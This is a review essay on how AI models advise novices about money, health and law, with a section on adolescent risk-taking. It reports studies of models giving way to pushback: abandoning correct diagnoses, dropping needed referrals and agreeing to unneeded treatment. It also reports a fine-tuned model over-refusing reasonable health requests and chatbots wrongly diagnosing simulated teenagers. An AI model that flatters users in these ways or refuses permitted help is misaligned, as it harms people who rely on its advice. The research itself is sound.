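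### Asking for missing facts, and judging the advice

An assistant can make up for a poor question by asking questions of its own, as a human adviser must. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested this with 64 people. Each participant played an investor whose preferences were only implied in a 150–200-word story. One investor, for example, wanted stable returns and regular dividends from well-established companies. The assistant had to work out these preferences by asking questions.

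Participants then discussed several companies with an assistant and rated each one as an investment. A financial expert had already scored how well each company suited the investor, so the researchers could check whether the conversations led people to suitable choices.

The assistants often did as well as human advisers at finding out what investors wanted, but they could struggle when an investor's needs conflicted. Personalised advice could improve people's choices if the assistant had understood their preferences correctly. Otherwise, it had little effect or even steered them towards unsuitable companies, so advice based on a mistaken profile can be worse than advice based on no profile.

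The student has conflicting needs, since he wants to double his money but must pay a tuition bill in four months. None of these audits tested a plan like his. Assistants would probably warn him about an obvious fraud, but the risk in his plan is harder to spot because the product is legitimate. He might also leave out the bill, describe himself as comfortable with risk and ask only which option to buy. Ambiguous products, missing facts and poorly framed questions each weakened the advice in at least one audit, and a novice's question can easily combine all three. A useful audit would present such a plan to current models without the deadline and record whether they ask when the student needs the money.

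An audit of an assistant's advice doesn't show what the user does next. Choukhmane and colleagues stress that their results describe the effect of following advice, which may differ greatly from the effect of receiving it. People might ignore a sound recommendation to save and act on a risky tip from the same conversation.

Takayanagi and colleagues observed people's choices, though the participants were role-playing and had none of their own savings at stake. In one part of the research, each participant compared two assistants. The researchers made one extroverted, more agreeable and less conscientious, and gave the other roughly the opposite traits. People were more satisfied with the extroverted assistant and felt more emotional trust in it, even though it gave worse advice, so their satisfaction was a poor guide to which assistant was helping them invest well. The personalities differed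 in several ways at once, so agreeableness may not have been the cause.

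## Tests of health and legal advice

People describing a headache or a dispute with a landlord sometimes leave out the most important fact, as the student with his tuition money easily could. Researchers have tested assistants' health advice much more than their legal advice. Most of the health tests use scripted or simulated patients, but a large trial with members of the public suggests that simulations miss many of the problems real users have.

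### Requests that rest on a mistake

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write text that assumed a drug was safer under one name than under another. In one example from Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, the user says that Tylenol has new side effects and asks for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead. Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, a painkiller called paracetamol in Britain, so neither can be safer than the other. The researchers had already found that the models could match such names almost perfectly, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the results.

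GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, and Meta's small Llama3-8B complied with 47. The larger Llama3-70B did best but refused only 21.

Changing the prompt helped. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse, GPT-4 refused 32 requests and GPT-4o refused 31, though the Llama models hardly changed. When the prompt also told them to recall the facts about the drugs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 requests and gave the right reason. Llama3-8B also refused most requests, but usually without explaining why. A patient who gets a refusal without an explanation still doesn't know that the two names refer to the same drug, and might take a full dose of each.

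A reminder of this kind has to point to the relevant fact, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prepare one for every mistake a user might make. They therefore also fine-tuned two models on 300 illogical requests paired with refusals, then tested them on 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs that weren't in the training examples. GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100, and Llama3-8B's from 30 to 99.

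The fine-tuned models also refused some reasonable requests, complying with only 15 and 12 out of 20. Chen and colleagues consider this a successful balance because the models explained these refusals and scored about as well as before on general tests. Twenty requests are too few for a precise estimate, but an assistant that refused a quarter of sensible health questions would leave many people who rely on it without help.

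*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a user objects to an answer. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 500 maths questions and 500 medical ones. The researchers then argued for a wrong answer when the model was right and for the right answer when it was wrong. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases, and three-quarters of those changes were improvements.

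The overall figure combines very different results for the two subjects. About 90% of the changes in maths led to the right answer, compared with only about 52% in medicine, where the user's objection was almost as likely to make a right answer wrong as to correct a wrong one. Part of the gap may reflect how often the first answers were right, since only a right answer can get worse. Objections with an invented citation and abstract did the most damage, and a patient who has found a bad article online might argue in much the same way.

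### Patients who push back

The models in both of those studies are now old. Tests from 2026 cover newer models and apply pressure for longer. They show that a safe first answer is weak evidence that a model's later advice will be safe.

Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, scripted 600 conversations in which a user defends an unsafe belief, for instance about taking two products that both contain acetaminophen. The user first asks a question that includes the belief. In the next three messages, the user appeals to personal experience, then to what friends and family say, then to articles or videos. In the last message, the user demands agreement.

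The 20 models supported the unsafe belief in 5.9% of first replies, 58.5% of replies after the appeal to personal experience, and 75.7% of replies after the final demand. The most resistant model, GPT-5.4 Mini, supported the belief at least once in about half of its conversations. An instruction not to be sycophantic reduced unsafe agreement from 58.0% to 43.9% of replies, but it delayed the first unsafe agreement by less than one turn on average.

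Joy and Farhan counted a reply as unsafe if it supported the belief at all, even if it also gave sound warnings. Every conversation escalated in the same order, so it's unclear from the results whether articles persuade models better than anecdotes or whether models give in more as a conversation goes on. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) helps separate these explanations. Fabricated evidence made models more sycophantic when it came in the opening question, but less so when it came after they had answered. Results also varied more between medical questions than between models, so a model's average score doesn't reliably predict how it will handle a particular complaint.

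In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) kept the medical facts fixed and varied only what the patient believed. Nine models ranked the five most likely diagnoses for each of 1,391 cases. A simulated patient then insisted on a particular diagnosis for three turns without reporting any new symptoms. Some patients named a plausible but wrong disease, and others named one that the researchers had invented.

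The models included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which in October 2026 powered the free versions of the two most widely used assistants. The table compares them with Google's older Gemma-3-27B and with MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma with extra medical training.

| Result after three turns | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemma-3-27B | MedGemma-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient named a plausible wrong one | 29.5% | 41.5% | 79.2% | 48.3% |
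| Adopted an invented disease | 0% | 2.8% | 50.0% | 26.2% |
| Accuracy lost on exam-style cases when the patient named a plausible wrong diagnosis | About 12 points | About 12 points | 31.9 points | 17.1 points |

The two newer assistants were clearly better at rejecting nonsense. They adopted the plausible wrong diagnosis in only 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations, but often switched to a third diagnosis that neither they nor the patient had favoured at first. A test that recorded only whether the model agreed with the patient would miss most of these changes.

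Even when patients expressed only mild doubt and offered no alternative theory, the leading diagnosis changed in 65% of conversations on average. Models also dropped between 27% and 94% of the diagnoses they had rated most certain. Some of this is instability rather than sycophancy, because GPT-5.6 Luna dropped 19.5% of these diagnoses when the patient only asked a clarifying question. For most of the other models, though, asking one had much less effect than objecting.

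These cases used more clinical language than most patients would, and the researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning. But reasoning doesn't reliably help. In Joy and Farhan's tests, it delayed unsafe agreement in three models and sped it up in a fourth.

Chatbots can also give way most often where doing so is most dangerous. People with sleep apnoea repeatedly stop breathing at night and may doze off while driving. epocrates' *AI chatbots cave under pressure on sleep apnea advice* (2026) reports a study of the five most widely used free chatbots, with fictional patients who all needed referral to a specialist. The chatbots recommended referral in all 350 conversations with cooperative patients. When patients with the same symptoms played them down and resisted, the chatbots kept to that advice in only 64.3% of conversations. They gave way most often in the most severe cases, including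 those where the patient was at risk while driving. In those driving cases, they usually dropped the referral without mentioning driving.

None of the chatbots overstated the risk, but they had little opportunity to, because every patient in the study needed a referral. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite problem, with patients who demanded treatment they didn't need. Nineteen models played an emergency doctor, with the relevant guideline in their instructions, and faced ten rounds of persuasion. At least one model always gave in, and two never did. Newer and larger models weren't consistently better at resisting.

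The models agreed to 44.0% of requests for an unnecessary brain scan, 37.9% of requests for antibiotics and 27.2% of requests for opioids. They may have agreed to fewer opioid requests because the harm is easier to see, much as Powdthavee's models warned most firmly about obvious frauds. Together, the two studies show why general caution wouldn't be enough, since an agreeable model can support too little care for a patient who wants to avoid doctors and too much for one who wants every available test.

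People other than the patient can also sway a model's advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, in which family or friends sometimes played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation by 11.7, mostly towards less urgent care, though the margin of error is very wide, from 3.7 to 36.6. In the same test, the service recommended evaluation within 24–48 hours instead of a visit to an emergency department for more than half of emergencies. Rates like this may depend on how the researchers phrase the cases.

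### When real people ask

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Each person read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined facing them at home. They chose a level of care, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each consulted a different model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web). A control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service (NHS) website.

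| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

Although the models did very well alone, people who used them chose the right level of care only about as often as the control group, which used ordinary searching. The model users were worse at naming a relevant condition, with the control group's odds of success 1.76 times as high.

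Part of the explanation is that users left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. Across the trial, the models' responses included a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, well below the models' score when given the full scenario.

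Averaged over the three models, the share of cases with a relevant condition fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the user's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions users then listed, 38.7% were right, so these novices, who had no means of judging the suggestions, chose among them only slightly better than at random.

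The wording of a message could also change the advice. Two people sent very similar descriptions of symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, answers could change dramatically when a user said a headache had come on "suddenly". A doctor would ask how quickly the headache began, but a patient may not know that this matters.

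Bean and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy, and their results show that an assistant can fail a novice without being sycophantic. But some users asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the replies. Something similar happened in Bo and colleagues' pilot sessions, where the agreeable chatbot confirmed a student's theory.

The trial also casts some doubt on the tests with simulated patients. When GPT-4o played the patient, it did much better with the same models than people did, and its results didn't predict which scenarios people would get wrong. The pushback tests may mislead in a similar way. Real patients might give up after one objection or stop reading at the first reassuring sentence, and few would keep arguing for as long as the scripted patients do.

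The people in the trial used models from 2024. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it had since retired the tested model and that its newer ones were significantly better at health questions. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with real people and current models, so we don't know how much current models help their users. More medical knowledge alone would probably help little, because the old models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given all the facts. Newer models would have to ask better questions and make the most important advice harder to miss.

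Doctors rely heavily on asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases. Google has tried a chatbot that takes such histories at a clinic in Boston. Ninety-eight patients used it up to five days before an appointment, and its suggestions included the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six conversations. The chatbot study had no comparison group, and Google's parent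 company paid for it.

Purpose-built symptom checkers have also shown some promise. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which such a tool reduced patients' uncertainty and led them to use health services more appropriately. Neither example shows that a general-purpose assistant would do as well for someone at home without a doctor watching.

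### Legal advice and lay people

Law seems to have no equivalent of Bean and colleagues' trial. The main experiments measure how willing people are to act on an assistant's legal advice, which only partly determines whether the advice helps them.

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) collected answers from GPT-4o and lawyers to 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law. Real posts on a Reddit forum inspired the questions. Lay people then rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

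Fifty people rated answers from GPT-4o and from lawyers without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o's answers averaged 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. In a second experiment, with 78 people, GPT-4o's lead was smaller (7.08 against 6.82). Another 50 people, who knew the source, rated the two about equally. In a third experiment, 110 people told the two apart better than chance, so the preference doesn't come from a complete inability to recognise AI writing.

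Professionals may be more suspicious of AI-written text than laypeople. *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) found that 75 lawyers and law students clearly preferred documents they believed a person had written. But they were judging legal documents, not advice on their own problems, so the contrast is only suggestive.

The preference for GPT-4o's advice was small, and saying that one would act on advice is easier than acting on it. The ratings also don't measure whether the advice was right. Three of the published examples show how an answer can inspire confidence and still miss something important:

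- **A traffic ticket:** Someone asked about a ticket under the "Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o accepted that name and explained the supposed offence. The lawyer inferred that the ticket referred to a different law, the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, under which the offence is breaking an order that covers a particular road.
- **A tenant's dog:** A landlord had agreed to a dog but later pointed to a "no pets" clause. GPT-4o suggested that the promise might have changed the contract if the tenant could prove it. The lawyer called this a hard argument and warned that the lease might allow changes only in writing.
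- **A garden fence:** A council had objected to a fence's colour and material. GPT-4o advised the owner to comply. The lawyer replied that the planning rules limit only a fence's height, unless the property is listed or in a protected area.

In each case the lawyer supplied a rule or condition that the question had left out, while GPT-4o largely answered the question as the user had framed it. Its mistake didn't always favour the user, since the fence owner might have given up a right. Three examples can't show how often this happens, and GPT-4o is an old model. But they are legal examples of the silent agreement that Ye and colleagues found researchers rarely test.

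### Hearing only one side

An assistant usually hears about a lawsuit, like other quarrels, from only one party. Cheng and colleagues found that models sided with about half of the forum posters whom other people had judged to be in the wrong. In a similar test for law, researchers would give a model the losing side's account of decided cases, ask for that side's chance of winning, and compare the answers with the rulings.

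Testers could also check for flattery in legal disputes without knowing who deserved to win. For each of many disputes, they would give a model the claimant's account in one conversation and the defendant's in another, and ask each time for that side's chance of winning. If the model properly allows for having only one side's account, the two probabilities should add up to 100% on average. If it tells both sides that they have a 70% chance, it is overstating at least one side's chances.

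Such optimism can be expensive even for the party who wins. In an invented example, two people dispute £10,000, and a trial would cost each of them £1,500. If both correctly believe the claimant has a 50% chance of winning, the claimant expects to gain £3,500 from a trial after costs, and the defendant expects to lose £6,500. Any settlement between those sums suits both. If each instead believes their own chance of winning is 70%, the claimant won't accept less than £5,500 and the defendant won't pay more than £4,500. They go to trial and spend a combined £3,000 that a settlement would have saved.

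People who represent themselves in court have the most to gain from an assistant but are the least able to spot its mistakes. Schneiders and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 45% of people said they were likely to use a language model for legal advice in future, ranging from 25% for civil disputes to 58% for tenancy law. They also describe *Mata v. Avianca*, a claim against an airline in which a lawyer relied on cases that an AI system had invented. Someone with no legal training and no access to a legal database would probably be even less likely to notice that the cases were invented.

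Good figures on how many litigants use assistants, and on whether assistants help or hurt their cases, seem to be scarce. Counts of court decisions that mention invented cases are no substitute, because they leave out people whom an assistant helped and people whom an assistant discouraged from filing a good claim.

### Who notices the mistake

Errors in health and legal advice differ in how soon they show. If an assistant wrongly tells a patient to stay at home, the patient may get worse within hours, which signals them to seek help if there is still time. Other medical errors stay hidden, as when someone with sleep apnoea drives for years without a crash. In law, the first sign is often a reply from the other side or the court, weeks or months later. A person who has missed a deadline may notice no effect until they try to sue.

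Many errors in both fields are reversible. A patient can restart a medicine, and a court may let someone correct a badly drafted claim. But nothing reverses a disabling stroke, and people usually can't revive an expired right to sue or undo a settlement they have signed. Legal losses are mostly of money or rights, though losing a home or custody of a child can harm someone for much longer than many illnesses do.

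Health and legal advice differ most in who can correct a mistake. A doctor or pharmacist who hears about a bad plan wants the patient to do well. In a lawsuit, the opponent is best placed to find the mistake but may prefer to exploit it, and the judge has to stay neutral. The opponent will at least attack a weak argument that an assistant praised, but by then the user may already owe court fees.

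All of this assumes that the user reaches somebody who knows better. An assistant therefore does particular harm when it agrees that a problem can wait, because this keeps patients from seeing a doctor and lets claimants' deadlines pass. Few users seem to check elsewhere. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey of 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 12 had cross-checked the information and 30 had followed the advice. People were less likely to do either with chatbots than with search engines or health websites. The sample is small, and habits may have changed since.

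### When the alternative is no professional

For people who can't afford a doctor or a lawyer, an assistant that falls short of a professional may still be far better than nothing. But the fair comparison is with what they would otherwise do, which can be hard to beat. Bean and colleagues' control group had no professional either, but they could use search engines and the NHS website, and they did at least as well as people with a model. Current assistants may now be better than ordinary searching, and someone with no reliable free source in their own language could gain much more than a British adult in 2024.

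The potential gain may be larger in law, because general information is harder to apply to one's own dispute. An assistant can explain what a landlord's letter means, list the evidence a tribunal will need and turn an angry complaint into a clear one. The user can often check this help easily, for example by confirming a deadline with the court. GPT-4o's answer about the dog also suggested contacting the housing charity Shelter, which could have led the tenant to someone who would ask to see the lease.

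Users who ask whether to sue, settle or ignore a symptom depend on the assistant's judgment. But they have usually told it only one side of the story or some of the symptoms, and they may push back until it agrees. If they have no professional to consult, they also have nobody to catch its mistakes. A trial that randomly gave some tenants facing eviction an assistant, and others the usual leaflets and websites, would show whether the assistant's help outweighs the harm from its bad advice.

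## How adolescents take risks, and how assistants answer them

Almost everyone in the trials and experiments described so far was an adult. Teenagers are novices at most decisions about money, health and law, so the dangers that agreeable assistants pose to novices apply to them too. Being young might also add a separate danger. Psychologists have long studied how adolescents take risks and whose advice they follow, and other researchers have recently begun to test how assistants answer simulated teenagers.

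### Known and unknown odds

In surveys, adolescents take more real-life risks than children or adults do. *Heightened adolescent risk-taking* builds on a 2015 meta-analysis by Defoe and colleagues, the first to pool laboratory experiments in which everyone faces the same choices. In those experiments, adolescents still made riskier decisions than adults, but no riskier than children. When a task let people opt out of gambling altogether, adolescents took fewer risks than children.

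Experimenters usually tell participants the odds, but people rarely know them in everyday life. *Adolescents' risk-taking behavior is driven by tolerance to ambiguity* (Tymula, Rosenberg Belmaker and colleagues, 2012) compared choices with known and unknown odds. The researchers asked 33 adolescents aged 12–17 and 32 adults aged 30–50 to make 160 choices between a certain $5 and a lottery that paid either nothing or a prize of up to $125. Each lottery was a bag of 100 red and blue poker chips. Sometimes participants could see how many chips there were of each colour, and sometimes the researchers covered part of the bag. With 50 chips covered, participants knew only that their chance of winning was between 25% and 75%. At the end, the researchers picked one choice at random and paid out the result.

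When the odds were known, the adolescents gambled less often than the adults. But covering the chips put the adults off much more. In the researchers' model, a lottery with winning chance p, prize v and a covered share of chips A has a value of:

(p − βA/2) × v^α

α is a person's appetite for known risk, where 1 is neutral and lower values are more cautious. β is how strongly unknown odds put the person off. The estimates were α = 0.55 and β = 0.34 for adolescents, and α = 0.72 and β = 0.71 for adults. So with half the chips covered and a true chance of 50%, adolescents chose as if their chance were about 42%, and adults as if it were about 32%.

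The adolescents were more cautious than the adults when the odds were known, but not knowing the odds bothered them less. By the same formula, a known 50% chance of $50 is worth as much as a certain $14 to the adolescents and a certain $19 to the adults. With half the chips covered, the gamble is worth about $10 to both groups.

The sample was small, and the greater caution about known odds conflicts with the meta-analysis, so the finding about unknown odds is more important. *Adolescents display distinctive tolerance to ambiguity and to uncertainty* (Van den Bos and Hertwig, 2017) independently supports that finding. In its tests of 105 people aged 8–22, adolescents accepted unknown odds more readily than children or adults. The Max Planck Society's *The great unknown* reports that this tolerance peaked at around 13–15. Teenagers also looked for less information when they could find out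 more before choosing.

This matters for fragile plans, because the person making one often doesn't know the odds. Suppose a 16-year-old wants to put all her savings into a new cryptocurrency and has no idea how likely it is to collapse. If an assistant calls the plan exciting and doesn't mention the odds, an adult in her position might still hesitate because so much is unknown. The experiments suggest that a teenager would be less likely to hesitate for that reason, or to look for the missing facts herself.

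### Two accounts of teenage risk-taking

The dual-systems account, also called the imbalance account, attributes teenage risk-taking to uneven brain development. Regions that respond to reward and excitement become highly active early in adolescence, while the prefrontal regions that restrain impulses keep maturing for years. Until those regions mature, a teenager who can reason well about a danger may still take the risk when the reward is close or friends are watching.

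A well-known driving game fits this account. In *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making*, Gardner and Steinberg (2005) tested 306 people in three age groups (13–16, 18–22, and 24 and over), randomly assigning them to take the tests alone or with two others of their own age. Haddad, Harrison and colleagues (2014) describe the game in *Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts*. A traffic light turned orange, and the player decided how much further to drive. Driving further earned more points, but if the light turned red before the player stopped, the car crashed and the player lost all the points for that round.

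Risk-taking fell with age. People took more risks with others than alone, and they thought more about the benefits of risky behaviour than its drawbacks. Being with others affected the teenagers and the 18–22-year-olds more than the older adults.

The effect also depends on who is present. *The Influence of Different Kinds of Incentives on Decision-Making and Cognitive Control* lists later experiments in which it disappeared when a slightly older adult joined the group, or when the teenager's mother or an adult they didn't know was there.

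Romer, Reyna and Satterthwaite (2017) argue in *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking* that the dual-systems account fits only some teenagers, and that "risk-taking" covers several tendencies that develop differently.

| Tendency | How it changes with age | Who shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without thinking | Peaks in early adolescence | Mainly a minority whose self-control was already weak in childhood |
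| Gambling on known odds, or taking a small reward now over a larger one later | Declines from childhood onwards | Young people in general |
| Trying things whose odds are unknown | May peak in adolescence | Young people in general |

On this view, much adolescent risk-taking is exploration by people who lack experience. In a US survey of 1,800 young people, the appetite for new and exciting experiences peaked at about 19 in males and 16 in females. Young people with a strong appetite for such experiences tend to have better working memory, the opposite of what we would expect if weak mental control were the cause. Many harms also peak somewhat later than the dual-systems account would suggest. Cigarette and marijuana use peaks at around 20, and the share of driving deaths due to alcohol peaks between 21 and 34. At those ages, the brain's control systems are close to mature, but people still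 have little experience of adult life.

The argument from late harms isn't decisive, because opportunities to take risks also grow with age. Romer and colleagues acknowledge that adults supervise older teenagers less. Some versions of the dual-systems account also accept that self-control reaches adult levels by mid-adolescence, and attribute risk-taking to an unusually strong pull of reward. A direct test found no link between uneven brain development and the risks people remembered taking as adolescents, but it had only 33 participants.

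The two accounts suggest different dangers from an approving assistant. If teenagers take risks because their desire for reward is stronger than their self-control, encouragement is most dangerous when they are excited and about to act, and facts may not help much by then. If they take risks because they are exploring without experience, the main danger is that the assistant leaves out facts they would have used.

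Some evidence suggests that they do use such facts. In US surveys that began in 1975, teenagers used a drug less in years when they considered it more dangerous, with correlations of −0.83 for alcohol, −0.80 for cigarettes and −0.63 for marijuana. These figures don't prove that information works, because falling use might have changed how dangerous the drugs seemed, but they are evidence against the idea that teenagers simply ignore danger. Each account could also be right about different teenagers, and an assistant that knows only what the user has typed may have trouble telling an impulsive teenager from a curious one.

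### Whose encouragement teenagers follow

The driving game shows that the presence of friends matters, but not whether friends affect a player by watching or by speaking. Haddad and colleagues tested the two separately in a computer game with 40 adolescents aged 11–18 and 28 adults. On the riskiest rounds, players chose between a 10% chance of 900 points and a 90% chance of 100 points, both worth 90 points on average. The screen showed photographs of other players, who either watched or recommended one of the options. The researchers had invented these other players, and they excluded four of the adults for seeing through the set-up.

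| Situation | Adolescents who took the long shot | Adults who took the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Playing in private | 40% | 26% |
| Other players watching | 46% | 16% |
| Other players recommending the long shot | 73% | 91% |
| Other players recommending the safer bet | 31% | 9% |

The figures are average shares of rounds. Both groups tended to follow risky advice, but the adults followed it more. The adolescents were more inclined to resist safe advice. The researchers couldn't identify and exclude the adolescents who doubted that the other players were real. If many of them did, real peers would have influenced adolescents more than the experiment shows.

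Active encouragement also had a strong effect in driving experiments. In *Driving Under the Influence of Risky Peers*, adolescents crashed much more often in a simulator when their passengers liked taking risks and actively guided their decisions. *The Effect of Teenage Passengers on Simulated Risky Driving Among Teenagers* reports a randomised trial in which teenagers who had just been socially excluded generally drove more riskily beside a passenger who accepted risk than beside a passive one.

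*Digital Peer Interactions Affect Risk Taking in Young Adults* (MacLean, Geier and colleagues, 2014) tested something similar to an assistant's written encouragement. The 91 participants were students aged 18–25, so none was a minor. They chose in advance how many times to pump each balloon on a screen. Each pump earned a point, but a balloon that burst earned nothing.

Every student first played the game alone. In the second game, a control group played alone again. Between turns, the other students saw choices that were always 40% higher than their own earlier ones. One group believed that a computer program had picked these numbers at random, and another believed that they came from a student in the next room. A third group also received two short messages from that student, such as "I think you can go higher".

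In the middle of the game, all the students who saw higher numbers took more risks than the control group, even those who thought the numbers came from a computer. Over the last 15 balloons, only the students who had received messages still clearly took more risks than the control group. But no group had more than 24 people, and the message group didn't differ reliably from the groups that saw only numbers. The results suggest, but don't firmly establish, that encouragement prolongs risk-taking.

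Taking more risks wasn't necessarily a mistake. A balloon was about equally likely to burst at any point up to 128 pumps, so choosing n pumps earns n × (1 − n/128) points on average. The average is highest at 64 pumps. A student who went from 40 pumps to 56 would gain about four points per balloon, while one who went from 70 to 98 would lose almost nine. In Haddad and colleagues' game, the long shot was exactly as good as the safer bet. Both experiments show that encouragement can change how much risk young people take, but neither shows that it leads them into bad decisions.

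### Advice from adults and experts

In *Consider the Source* (2015), Lourenco, Decker and colleagues gave participants wrong advice and analysed results from 20 adolescents aged 12–17 and 25 adults aged 18–30. Participants had to learn by trial and error which of two treasure chests paid out more often. For one pair, someone about their own age recommended the worse chest, and for another pair, an adult who looked about 43 did. Each recommendation came with a photograph and a short message.

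Both age groups later overrated the chest that the older adult had recommended, and neither overrated the peer's, although the researchers had expected adolescents to follow the peer. The bias was small, at 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1, and no larger in adolescents than in adults. In an earlier experiment that Lourenco and colleagues describe, wrong advice that appeared on the screen and was not attributed to any person didn't bias children or adolescents, although similar advice had biased adults in other studies.

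*Differential neurobiological effects of expert advice on risky choice* (Engelmann, Moore and colleagues, 2012) found that an expert's cautious advice about gambles changed the choices of 12–14-year-olds and 15–17-year-olds more than those of adults. The researchers didn't test whether an expert who recommended risk would also have influenced adolescents more than adults.

These results don't fit the common belief that teenagers follow their friends and ignore adults. They also conflict on whether teenagers are easier to influence than adults. Compared with adults, adolescents responded more in Engelmann and colleagues' experiment, about equally in Lourenco and colleagues', and less to risky advice in Haddad and colleagues'. The reason for the conflict is unclear because the tasks differed in several ways and the last two studies had small samples.

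### From human advisers to an approving assistant

None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, so any conclusion about assistants is an inference. That inference depends largely on what kind of adviser teenagers consider an assistant to be.

If an assistant seems like a peer, its short encouraging messages may keep teenagers taking risks they would otherwise have abandoned. But real peers influence teenagers partly through the threat of rejection. An assistant can't exclude anyone from a group of friends, so its approval may matter less to a teenager than a classmate's.

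Engelmann and colleagues' results offer some hope that teenagers might take an assistant's warnings more seriously than adults do if it seems like an expert. But teenagers might trust its endorsement of a bad plan just as much. They may also be quick to see an assistant as an expert. *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that children are more likely than adults to judge information by surface cues such as confidence, and assistants usually sound confident.

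Teenagers might also treat an assistant's answer as text from a machine. The earlier experiment with unattributed advice suggests that such text might influence them less, but reading a few words on a screen is not much like having a conversation. MacLean and colleagues' students did respond at first to numbers they thought came from a computer.

In the driving experiments, an adult's presence removed the effect of peers. A teenager who talks to an assistant alone has no adult present. An assistant that raised doubts might partly fill that role, but one that approved of everything clearly wouldn't.

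The longer-term worry is that constant agreement deprives teenagers of practice in being wrong. The child development specialists consulted for *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) were concerned about validation that has no consequences. Adolescents learn partly from disagreement and embarrassment, which show them that their expectations were mistaken. The worry is plausible, but Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that research on how chatbots affect adolescents still lags behind their use. Any harm would also depend on how much of a teenager's feedback comes from assistants instead of parents, teachers and friends.

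### Simulated teenagers

Researchers often need parental consent to study minors, and Cha and colleagues note that this requirement tends to leave out the young people at highest risk. Much of the evidence on how assistants answer teenagers therefore comes from adults or AI models posing as teenagers.

Early tests of this kind looked for alarming replies. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which ChatGPT gave dangerous information about medication to users posing as teenagers. In another investigation, bots on Character.AI encouraged users with accounts registered to children to hide medical decisions or relationships from their parents. Such tests prove that a failure is possible but give little evidence of how common it is, and companies have since replaced many of the models.

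SAFE-Teen, from November 2026, is far more systematic. Twelve clinicians helped design it, and clinicians wrote its 106 scenarios, which cover urgent danger, health advice, and identity and relationships. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra played teenagers aged 13 to 17 in conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbot set-ups. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded 32,555 conversations against 22 safety criteria.

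The design lets the researchers see how a teenager's reactions change the chatbot's answers. When a chatbot suggested outside help, the researchers copied the conversation and had the teenager accept the help in one copy and decline it in the other. When a chatbot refused a request or set some other limit, the teenager accepted the limit, rephrased the request or applied emotional pressure.

The researchers also ran the scenarios with and without instructions to the chatbot on responding to teenage users. These gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people and avoid making the user emotionally dependent on it. The overall failure rate was 43.3% without the instructions and 24.9% with them. Without them, the rates for individual models ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

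These figures are higher than the chance of failure in a single conversation because a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario. One bad reply to a persistent teenager counted as a failure even if the replies in the other versions were good. Without the instructions, the failure rate was 19.9% when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it.

The instructions worked much better for some problems than others. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, although many of the improved replies only partly met the standard. Even with the instructions, chatbots wrongly gave a medical diagnosis in 66% of the relevant cases and a mental health diagnosis in 60%. They also missed indirect signs of suicide risk about half the time, with or without the instructions.

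Several of these failures became more common when a simulated teenager pushed back on a limit. The table shows the increase in percentage points.

| Type of failure | Without the instructions | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a mental health diagnosis | 11.8 | 9.9 |
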